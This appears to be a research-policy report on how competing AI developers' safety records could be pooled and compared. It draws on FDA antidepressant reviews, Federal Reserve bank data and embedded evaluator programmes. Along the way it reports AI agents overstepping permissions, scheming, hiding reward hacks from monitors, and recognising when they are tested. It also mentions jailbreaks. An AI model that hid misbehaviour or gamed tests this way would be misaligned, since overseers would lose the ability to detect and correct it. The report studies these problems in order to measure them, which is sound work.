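At each developer, broad permissions double the rate. In the pooled totals they appear to cut it by more than half, because the developer with the safer agents also gives them the most access. Comparing runs within each developer first, and then combining the comparisons, avoids this error. The random-effects model can also be used here, with yᵢ as the effect of broader permissions at developer i. This effect may vary less between developers than the rates do.

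### Separating a method from the company that uses it

Suppose two of the five developers train their agents on tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and these two have the lowest rates of overstepping. A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce this result. If the training made no difference, any two of the five developers would be equally likely to have the lowest rates. The five developers form ten possible pairs, so the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the training has no effect, is 0.1.

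Company totals cannot give a p-value below 0.1 here, even if each total covers a billion runs. If only one of the five developers used the method, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.2. With six developers split evenly, there would be 20 possible groupings, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.05, the conventional threshold. A p-value of 0.1 is still some evidence, and it would count for more if experiments on small models had already pointed the same way.

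A smaller p-value wouldn't show that the training caused the difference either. The two developers might also have bigger safety teams or give their agents easier work. According to Hammad and colleagues, such a factor is a confounder if it affects the risk, is associated with the treatment, and is not a step by which the treatment works. Task difficulty could meet all three conditions, so researchers should adjust for it. Run length might not meet the third, because the training could work by getting agents to give up sooner. Adjusting for run length would then remove part of the benefit that researchers want to measure.

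Records with one row per run, instead of one total per company, make these adjustments possible. Researchers can compare runs on similar tasks with the same tools and permissions. But if a company trains all its agents the same way, every one of its runs has the same value for training method, so even a million rows give researchers only one company's choice to learn from. The adjustments also assume that the records include every factor that matters.

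Researchers can address this by comparing changes over time. Suppose one developer adopts the training in March, and its rate then falls from 20 per million runs to 10. Over the same months, the rate at developers that haven't adopted it falls from 20 to 16. Subtracting their fall of 4 from the adopter's fall of 10 leaves a reduction of 6 per million that may be due to the training. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the companies and any trend they share.

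If all five developers adopt the method in different months, there are 120 possible orders of adoption, so a permutation test that shuffles the order can give a p-value as low as 1/120, or about 0.008. Staggered changes can provide much stronger evidence than a single comparison between companies.

The comparison is valid only if the companies would have followed the same trend had none of them adopted the method, and if nothing else relevant changed at the adopter at the same time. The second condition is hard for AI developers to meet, because a new model version usually combines many changes. A company that adopts a safety method straight after an unusually bad month will also probably see its rate fall anyway. And if rivals copy the method before they record having done so, the comparison will understate its effect.

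Changes in monitoring can be especially misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to search old test runs, where it found incidents it hadn't known about. A safety method introduced in the same weeks could have appeared to cause the incidents. Researchers should date each event by when it happened, not when someone found it, and ask companies to log changes in monitoring as carefully as changes in training.

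### Events that never reach the record

Companies can only supply the events they notice and choose to report. For a given type of event:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Suppose Developer A's agents commit 10 violations per million runs. A detects 80% of them and reports 90% of those, so the pool contains 7.2 per million. Developer B's agents commit 20 per million, but B detects 30% and reports half of those, so the pool contains 3 per million. B's violation rate appears to be less than half of A's, although it is actually twice as high. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty in both figures but would not correct the ranking.

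Drug researchers have a similar problem, which they call detection bias. Hammad and colleagues give the example of Mirapex, a Parkinson's drug that can cause swelling. Because of the swelling, doctors may check these patients more thoroughly for heart failure, which would inflate the apparent link between the drug and heart failure. The ratio between groups would still be accurate if doctors missed the same share of cases in every group, but not if the shares differed, as they probably do between AI companies.

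In alignment research, the detection rate can also depend on the behaviour under study, because a model that conceals its misbehaviour lowers the rate even when the company's monitoring stays the same. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning is an example. On a rough reading of its figures, a monitor that relied on the model's own admissions would have gone from catching 89% of hacks to 64%. The company would have recorded 10% fewer hacks when the actual number had risen by about a quarter.

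A clean record is also weaker evidence when detection is poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough the search for harm was before applying the rule of three. If only a fraction of events reach the record, the bound becomes 3/(n × detection rate × reporting rate). For B, with 200,000 runs and a combined rate of 15%, the bound rises from 1.5 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

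The equation leaves out false alarms, which can far outnumber real violations when violations are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms per million runs, ten times the number of real violations at Developer A. A person would need to confirm the flagged events before they enter the pool.

### What public incident data leave out

Events can be lost at more points on the way to a public database than they would be on the way to a regulator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages an event must pass to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and get that record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If 80% of events survived each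 stage, 26% would reach the database. If 50% survived each stage, fewer than 2% would.

The events that do get recorded aren't representative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, notes that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The bias also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper adds that figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each company invests in detection.

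Even the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on the database. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The gap exists partly because the OECD's software groups news articles only within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can be counted as a new incident.

Some researchers have tried to correct for these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incident counts by estimates of how widely people use each type of system, models the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to adjust for public attention. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X instead of news reports. They found 698 incidents related to scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that users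 or developers didn't intend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater public interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but growing use of agents might. To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of agent runs, which developers hold.

The number of bad responses can rise while the rate of bad responses falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the US responded badly to users who raised suicide or self-harm. Conversations that went badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations on the subject tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers had to assume that OpenAI's published percentages applied to every company's chatbot. Comparable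 figures from the other developers would have made that assumption unnecessary.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute data of this kind. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he reports that after eight years they have not shared it as he had hoped, partly because written records of harm can help people who sue.

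### Taxonomies and blind recoding

A larger pool would still be hard to analyse if companies sorted their incidents into different categories. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing classification schemes into those that classify the harm and those that classify the cause. A harm category such as "financial loss" is little help to someone studying why an agent ignored an instruction. Among the schemes that classify causes, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) records the technical reason for a failure and marks each label as "known" or "potential".

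The AI Incident Database hosts several of these schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found that most of the database's reports contain only basic details. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is stricter and requires each entry to cover the agent's architecture, the mechanism of the failure and the controls on the agent, with a field marked as missing when public sources don't support an answer. This helps with statistics because a blank could otherwise mean either that a safeguard was absent or that nobody knew.

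Pooled records would need similar fields for alignment questions, such as whether the agent understood that it lacked permission and whether it concealed what it did. Any fixed list of fields will become outdated, however. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme built around the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", while constant revision would make different years hard to compare. If a pool keeps the original narratives and logs, researchers can reclassify old events whenever the categories change.

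Researchers should classify the events themselves, because a company's staff know whose model they are describing and may prefer "misconfiguration" to "deception". In blind recoding, someone removes the company's name, the model's name and the company's own conclusion from each record, and two trained readers then classify the event separately. The blinding won't be perfect, since readers will recognise famous incidents and perhaps a model's writing style.

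The two readers' agreement shows how reliable the categories are, but the raw percentage can overstate that reliability. Suppose that each reader marks 100 of 1,000 incidents as deception, and that only 50 of these are the same. The readers agree on 900 of the 1,000 incidents, or 90%, but readers who each marked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this chance agreement, gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. With a result like this, researchers should sharpen the definition of deception before they compare companies on it.

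Language models could do much of the reading. Mengesha and colleagues used one to search incident reports and found that its judgments fell within the range of those made by their human readers, though they say the test was too small to establish equivalence. A regulator that used one developer's model to classify every company's incidents would have to check that the classifications weren't biased towards that developer.

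### Measuring exposure and detection

A regulator could require each company to supply denominators for its violation counts, but would have to choose the unit carefully. Suppose two developers each record ten violations, one in a million runs averaging six minutes and the other in 100,000 runs averaging two hours. The second developer's violation rate is ten times the first's per run, but half the first's per hour of agent activity. Both units are valid, so companies should supply both totals, broken down by model version, type of task and permission level.

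Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for stating what a rate measures: how many events occurred, in what period, among which subjects, exposed to what? In alignment research, the question might be how many agent runs left the permitted area in a month, among those in which the task had no solution. If the question is written first, companies know which runs to count.

Estimating detection rates requires a test with known answers. An outside body could give every developer the same 200 recorded violations to mix into its ordinary logs without telling the staff who review those logs. If developer A's monitoring catches 160 and developer B's catches 60, their estimated detection rates are 80% and 30%. With 200 cases, each estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

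The test cases would have to resemble violations that actually occur. Every monitor would do well on old, obvious cases, and a company that had already seen the cases could tune its monitor to catch them. The body would need to keep the cases secret, replace them regularly and include some in which the agent hides what it is doing. Even then, the detection rate would cover only known kinds of misbehaviour, because nobody can plant an example of a failure that nobody has imagined yet.

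Comparing independent searches for the same events can also help estimate how many there were in total, including those that every search missed. Suppose automated monitoring finds 60 violations in a set of runs and human reviewers, working separately, find 40, of which 24 are on both lists. The monitoring found 24 of the reviewers' 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all violations, its 60 suggest a total of about 100. This method, called capture–recapture, works only if the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the blatant cases, the true total is higher. Companies already have more than one channel to compare. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

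Reporting rates are easier to measure, at least for an auditor with access to a company's internal records. The auditor can draw a random sample of events that staff noticed and check how many reached the pool. Aviation shows that high rates are possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation regulator's systems, where at least ten other sources supplement the main one.

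If an auditor sampled 100 noticed events at each of the two imaginary developers and found that A had reported 90 and B had reported 50, researchers could correct the misleading ranking. With enough runs to make counting error negligible, they would estimate A's true rate at between 9 and 12 violations per million runs and B's at between 14 and 31, allowing for error in both the monitoring test and the audit. They could say with some confidence that B's agents overstep more often, but not whether the difference is slight or threefold.

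## How drug and bank regulators study competitors' records

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled antidepressant trials from competing manufacturers and concluded that the drugs roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lets its economists publish research based on confidential records from the banks it supervises. AI developers' records lack several of the features that made these studies work.

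### Why one trial was not enough

Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so we can learn little about a drug from a patient who became suicidal while taking it. The FDA made this point to Congress in September 2004, in a statement printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005). Counting such cases doesn't help much either, because publicity can lead people to report more of them. In 1990 a group of doctors described six adults who, they believed, had become suicidal because of Prozac. Reports about Prozac then increased markedly, but publicity had increased too.

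A randomised trial deals with the first problem, because chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo. But the trials in young people were small. The 24 that the FDA combined had just over 4,400 patients, or about 180 each. If the true risk is 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo, a trial of that size with two equal groups would produce about four cases in one group and two in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap like that. A trial would need about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional threshold.

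Companies ran the trials largely because a 1997 law let the FDA extend a company's exclusive right to sell a drug if the company tested it in children. The trials were not designed to measure suicide risk. GlaxoSmithKline, which made Paxil, had recorded suicidal thoughts and attempts under "emotional lability", a label that also covered many other kinds of events. Andrew Mosholder, an FDA medical reviewer, noticed this, and the agency asked the company to look again. In May 2003 GlaxoSmithKline submitted a new analysis that suggested a higher risk on Paxil than on placebo.

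### Making the companies' records comparable

On 22 July 2003 the FDA asked the manufacturers of eight other antidepressants to repeat GlaxoSmithKline's analysis. The companies were to search their trial databases for text fragments such as "suic" and "overdose", then pick out the relevant events without knowing which patients had taken the drug.

The companies replied by late September, but they had interpreted the request in different ways. At least one had not kept its staff blind to the treatment. In another case, a signal that had looked strong to the FDA became weak when the manufacturer re-analysed it. Some companies counted almost everything they found as a suicide attempt, including a case in which a young girl had slapped herself on the face.

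So in October the FDA asked again, this time for data on every individual patient, which would let its statisticians adjust for differences between the groups. In November and December it sent further requests to make sure that the companies had found all the relevant events. It decided against classifying the events itself, because it lacked the expertise and its staff had already seen many of the cases and knew who had received the drug. Instead it hired Columbia University, which assembled a panel of specialists in youth suicide.

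The panel worked from written accounts of each event that did not reveal the treatment. Three of nine experts rated each event, according to Posner and Oquendo's *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*. The National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) lists the four categories that counted towards the main result: completed suicide, attempted suicide, preparation for an attempt, and suicidal thoughts.

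Columbia finished its classifications in July 2004, and they barely changed the result. By December 2003, Mosholder had found from the companies' first replies that serious suicidal events were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo in trials of depressed young people. His colleague Tarek Hammad used Columbia's classifications and found a ratio of 1.8.

The FDA had stopped Mosholder from presenting his conclusion to its outside advisers in February 2004. His supervisors thought the data were too rough and feared that a false alarm would lead patients to stop taking drugs that were helping them. A colleague showed the advisers the underlying figures, though not in detail, and in March the FDA asked manufacturers to add a milder warning about watching patients closely. British regulators had already told doctors in December 2003 not to treat depression in under-18s with any drug in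 the main class of modern antidepressants except Prozac.

The FDA's caution was defensible, since nobody knew in January that the recoding would confirm Mosholder's result. But the agency both controlled the pooled data and decided when to discuss them. If outside researchers had also held the data, the advisers could have heard both views in February.

### Twice the risk in young people

The combined analysis found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo, as the FDA reported in October 2004 in *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*. No patient in the trials died by suicide. The risk on the drugs was 1.95 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. Results varied between trials, even between trials of the same drug. Hammad and two colleagues published the analysis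 in a medical journal in 2006.

In September 2004 the FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The agency then ordered one for all antidepressants, listing 32 brand names, although the analysis had covered only nine drugs.

The advisers also wanted a similar review of trials in adults. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) describes how the FDA did it. The agency asked eight companies to list every trial they knew of, and to explain why they wanted to leave any out. It could check these lists against its own files, because companies must submit almost all drug trials on people in the US to the FDA in advance. A company would have struggled to leave out an inconvenient trial unnoticed.

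The companies supplied 406 trials in a standard file format. The FDA removed duplicates, very small trials and a few others, leaving 372 trials with 99,231 patients. Most of the trials were unpublished. The agency had too many patients to organise the classification itself, so the companies did it using Columbia's method, with three blinded raters for each event. FDA staff checked the events that companies had discarded as false matches, such as "epigastric pain", which contains the string "gas".

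The table shows suicidal thoughts or behaviour among adults in the trials for psychiatric conditions. An odds ratio above 1 means a higher risk on the drug. Because these events are rare, the odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of the two risks.

| Age | Cases on the drug | Cases on placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) |
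| 25 to 64 | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) |
| 65 and over | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) |
| All adults | 314 of 50,043 | 197 of 27,164 | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) |

The figure for all adults suggests that the drugs are mildly protective, but it depends on the ages of the trial participants and would have been higher with more young patients. For adults under 25, the interval just includes 1, but when the researchers counted only attempts and preparations, the odds ratio was 2.30 (interval 1.04 to 5.09). An average over all of a developer's agents could mislead in the same way if a safeguard helped on short tasks but did harm on long ones.

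Even among this many patients, only eight died by suicide, so the odds ratio for deaths could have been anything from 0.41 to 10.99. Tests for differences in risk between drugs mostly found none, though there was some indication of them within the main modern class. A pooled study of AI records may likewise be better at showing that a problem is common across companies than at ranking them.

In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to people under 25. It also added a statement that depression and some other psychiatric disorders themselves raise the risk of suicide, as Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported.

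### Did the warning do harm?

Critics think the warning frightened doctors and families away from treating depression. The Hospitalist cites evidence that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer cases in children after it appeared. Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* reports that suicides among people aged 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, then rose from 4.4 in 2005 to 7.2 in 2017. In the Cato Institute's *Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), Khan and colleagues call for the FDA to remove the warning. They add that suicide rose much less among people aged 55 and over, to whom the warning doesn't apply.

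Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), who worked on the FDA's analyses, replied in the same magazine with *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*. They accept that the concern is legitimate but deny that the warning caused the deaths. They are defending their own work, though Mosholder is also the reviewer whose early findings the agency held back. An earlier commentary, *Duty to Warn*, likewise argues that the trial evidence justifies the warning.

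The fall in diagnoses is reasonable evidence that the warning changed what doctors did. The evidence that the warning affected suicides is much weaker. It comes from a difference-in-differences comparison of young people with the over-55s, and much besides the warning changed in young people's lives between 2005 and 2017. The FDA's 2009 paper raised a similar objection to studies that credited antidepressants with falling suicide rates. Those studies compared trends across whole populations, where prosperity or better mental health services could explain both the rise in prescriptions and the fall in deaths.

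The trials could not settle this dispute because they had randomised who received the drug, not who was exposed to the warning. A regulator that publishes an alarming finding about AI could face the same difficulty. If it reports that a widely used monitoring method misses most deception, some developers might drop the method without replacing it. The regulator would need to plan before publishing how to detect that, for example by continuing to collect the same records afterwards.

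### Research on confidential bank records

Since 2011 the Federal Reserve has collected detailed records from the largest US banks for its stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe downturn. The collection was not intended as a research database, but the Fed's own economists also use it, as Nichols describes in *Using Confidential Supervisory Data for Supervisory Monitoring, Internal Analysis and External Research* (2015). At that time 32 firms filled in 22 different forms, some of which covered individual loans, with details of the borrower, the collateral and the payment history. Fed staff go back to a bank when its entries are missing or inconsistent.

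Economists at the Fed can use the records for papers published as their own views. They need approval for each project before working with the data. Anything they publish must be aggregated enough that a reader can't identify a particular bank or borrower, even indirectly. An equivalent rule for AI would be much harder to satisfy with only five developers. The FDA, by contrast, published the adult results drug by drug.

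One of the Fed papers compared commercial property loans that banks kept with similar loans that they sold to investors. Banks were significantly more likely to extend the loans they kept, which suggests they are better placed to fund risky projects that may need flexible terms. Another paper studied operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, which are probably banking's closest equivalent to AI incidents. Its author had to devise a way to compare losses across banks before he could relate them to economic growth. Neither study had randomised data, so other differences between the loans or the banks could explain part of the results.

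The access Nichols describes is for Federal Reserve staff. In 2013 advisers to the Office of Financial Research, a US government body that also holds unique financial data, recommended a programme for visiting academics (*Research Subcommittee*, 2013). They noted that academics were very interested and that many projects would cost the office little, and they suggested studying how the Census Bureau admits outside researchers to its data. Admitting outside researchers may suit AI better than the Fed's approach, because most people who could analyse alignment records don't work for a regulator.

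Confidentiality rules can also restrict the companies that supplied the information. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) govern who may see confidential supervisory information, and bank employees who share it risk criminal penalties. In January 2026, the Fed's vice chair for supervision said the Fed was reviewing the rules, partly to help banks coordinate against fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). If an AI regulator copied the rules without an exception for safety warnings, a developer that reported a dangerous failure might then find it harder to warn its rivals.

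### Which of these conditions AI records meet

The FDA's letters were requests, but the companies that received them needed its approval to sell their products. Compulsion isn't always necessary, since airlines and carmakers pool some safety data voluntarily. But the adult analysis also depended on the FDA knowing which trials existed. AI regulators have no comparable list of training runs or safety experiments, so they can't tell when a developer has left one out. Some laws now require reports of severe incidents, so AI records partly meet this condition for incidents, but they hardly meet it for the other three kinds of record.

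Most AI records also lack randomisation. Incident reports and logs of internal use are like the bank data, better for describing patterns than for identifying causes. Safety-team findings are more promising because many come from experiments. AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can restart the same model from the same point hundreds of times, with and without a change, whereas a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo for the same episode of depression. A regulator that wanted to imitate the FDA's study would do best to start by collecting experimental results.

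AI developers do not yet share a format or definitions, but neither did the drug companies in 2003. The FDA spent about a year making their records comparable. *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments* explains that the FDA did not recommend until 2010 that all new psychiatric trials record suicidal events in a way that fits Columbia's categories. Researchers can therefore overcome the lack of a standard if the original material survives. Agents' logs contain far more detail than a doctor's short account of an event, but developers would have to keep them.

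A pooled study could be useful even with few AI developers. The adult analysis included only eight companies, but it was strong because it compared patients on the drug with patients on placebo within each of 372 trials. If AI developers each supplied dozens of experiments on the same safety method, a pooled study could estimate the method's average effect at these companies fairly well. With so few companies, it would still be hard to explain why the effect differed between them.

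The FDA and the Fed both had staff who already knew the industry and could analyse the data. The FDA's reviewers were familiar with many of the trials, which helped them spot errors, and the agency hired Columbia for the one skill it lacked. In AI, people with this knowledge work mainly at the developers, the safety institutes and nonprofits such as METR. A regulator could hire them or contract the work out, as the FDA did.

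Drug researchers can assume that the thing they study stays the same, and this is the condition that AI records are furthest from meeting. Sixteen months passed between GlaxoSmithKline's report and the advisers' vote. The adult data took a year to arrive, and the paper came out almost three years after that. The results still applied, because Paxil was the same drug in 2009 as in 2003. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that time. Pooled studies of AI should therefore focus on things that outlast a single model, such as training methods and types of task, and developers should agree on definitions before the events occur.

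## What companies and nonprofits have pooled without a regulator

Leading developers have shared some safety information with each other since 2025, and two now let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No regulator ordered this, so at least some of competitors' confidential material can be brought together without one. But nobody has yet used such voluntary arrangements to produce rates of misbehaviour that can be compared across all the leading developers, and the companies still decide what outsiders may see and publish.

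### What developers have shared with each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. According to *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*, OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on alignment tests. OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did worse, particularly in scenarios involving misuse. Ranking the two companies would have hidden this difference between OpenAI's models.

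The companies gave each other access to models, not records, which is useful because a rival's tests may look for failures that a model's own makers never thought of. But models differ in how often they notice they are being tested. The same article cites a finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models scheme against their developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in 58% of scenarios, against 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. If two companies' models differed that much, a shared test would partly compare how well they recognise tests. Records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this problem.

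The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the only standing exchange among these arrangements. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May 2026, sets out what the agreement covers:

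- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, one of which is safety research. The agreement is better suited to sharing information about outside attacks than about misalignment. A company could probably share the discovery that its agents can get around a safeguard, since this is a weakness in the model's safety. It's less clear that the agreement covers a misapplied training penalty, a safety method that didn't work, or the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Researchers would need all of these for the studies of training accidents, failed methods and break-ins.

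The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and helped develop resources on misuse. Its brief doesn't describe any of the improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies learned from each other.

The Forum says companies hold back information if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing a competitive advantage, and hold back more when the law is unclear about what they may share. It particularly wants to avoid telling other members about a problem triggering a legal duty to report it. It proposes that governments require reports only of precisely defined incidents, and that companies share near misses and anomalies through voluntary channels.

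The Forum's point about incentives is plausible, although an industry body has an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties. McGregor, who has no such interest, also names lawsuits as a reason companies don't contribute to the AI Incident Database. But near misses are probably much more common than serious incidents, so under the Forum's proposal most of the useful data would go into an exchange that, for now, only its members can use. The Forum says it is working to admit other developers and exploring what it could share with governments.

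On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems. On 15 September OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him comparing this to cooperation among airlines, and reports that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Lehane's reported remarks are about coordination in general and don't mention exchanging records, so they are evidence that the companies are willing to talk but not that they have pooled anything.

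### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have shown nonprofits much more than they have shown each other. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information for a single report on catastrophic risk, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

METR had this kind of access earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. But METR had to assume many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and it did not think its methods would work against a developer that tried to game the review.

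An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, has less need to rely on the company's answers. The main argument for this approach, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who can watch training and internal use could also see most of the records that alignment researchers want.

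Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in his September essay, and compared it to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of the programme on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

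Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". But researchers need training information to explain why one company's models misbehave more than another's. Under these terms, METR may be able to work out the explanation but not publish the evidence for it.

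Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, evaluators' results from two companies may not be comparable. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

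OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and divided the work among four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Question | Material from OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, saved versions from training, records of training interventions, behaviour flagged by monitors |
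| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documentation |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Access for researchers embedded at OpenAI |

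A pooled study would need much of this material. Records of training interventions, for example, could show whether a company had misapplied a penalty and what it did next. OpenAI has agreed to show them to outsiders without being forced to, as Mowshowitz points out. Goodfire is a partial exception because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

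The terms for publication are stricter. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That protects against OpenAI's executives hiding bad news from the board, but doesn't help researchers compare internal models across companies.

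Rules about conversations with staff may matter even more. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

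These limits would most hinder the study of failed methods, because an evaluator who can't browse messages or talk freely with staff may never learn that a poorly documented experiment took place.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

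### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR has published one large study under terms like these. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

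In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous.

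METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. That may be enough for a public judgment about risk, but it isn't enough for research. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't weigh these themselves. They also can't combine a redacted result with results from other companies, because that requires each company's estimate, its margin of error and a description of the measurement method.

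Cotra (2026) makes this criticism more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Evaluators are therefore trying to check companies' statements before anyone has settled what companies should state or how to measure it.

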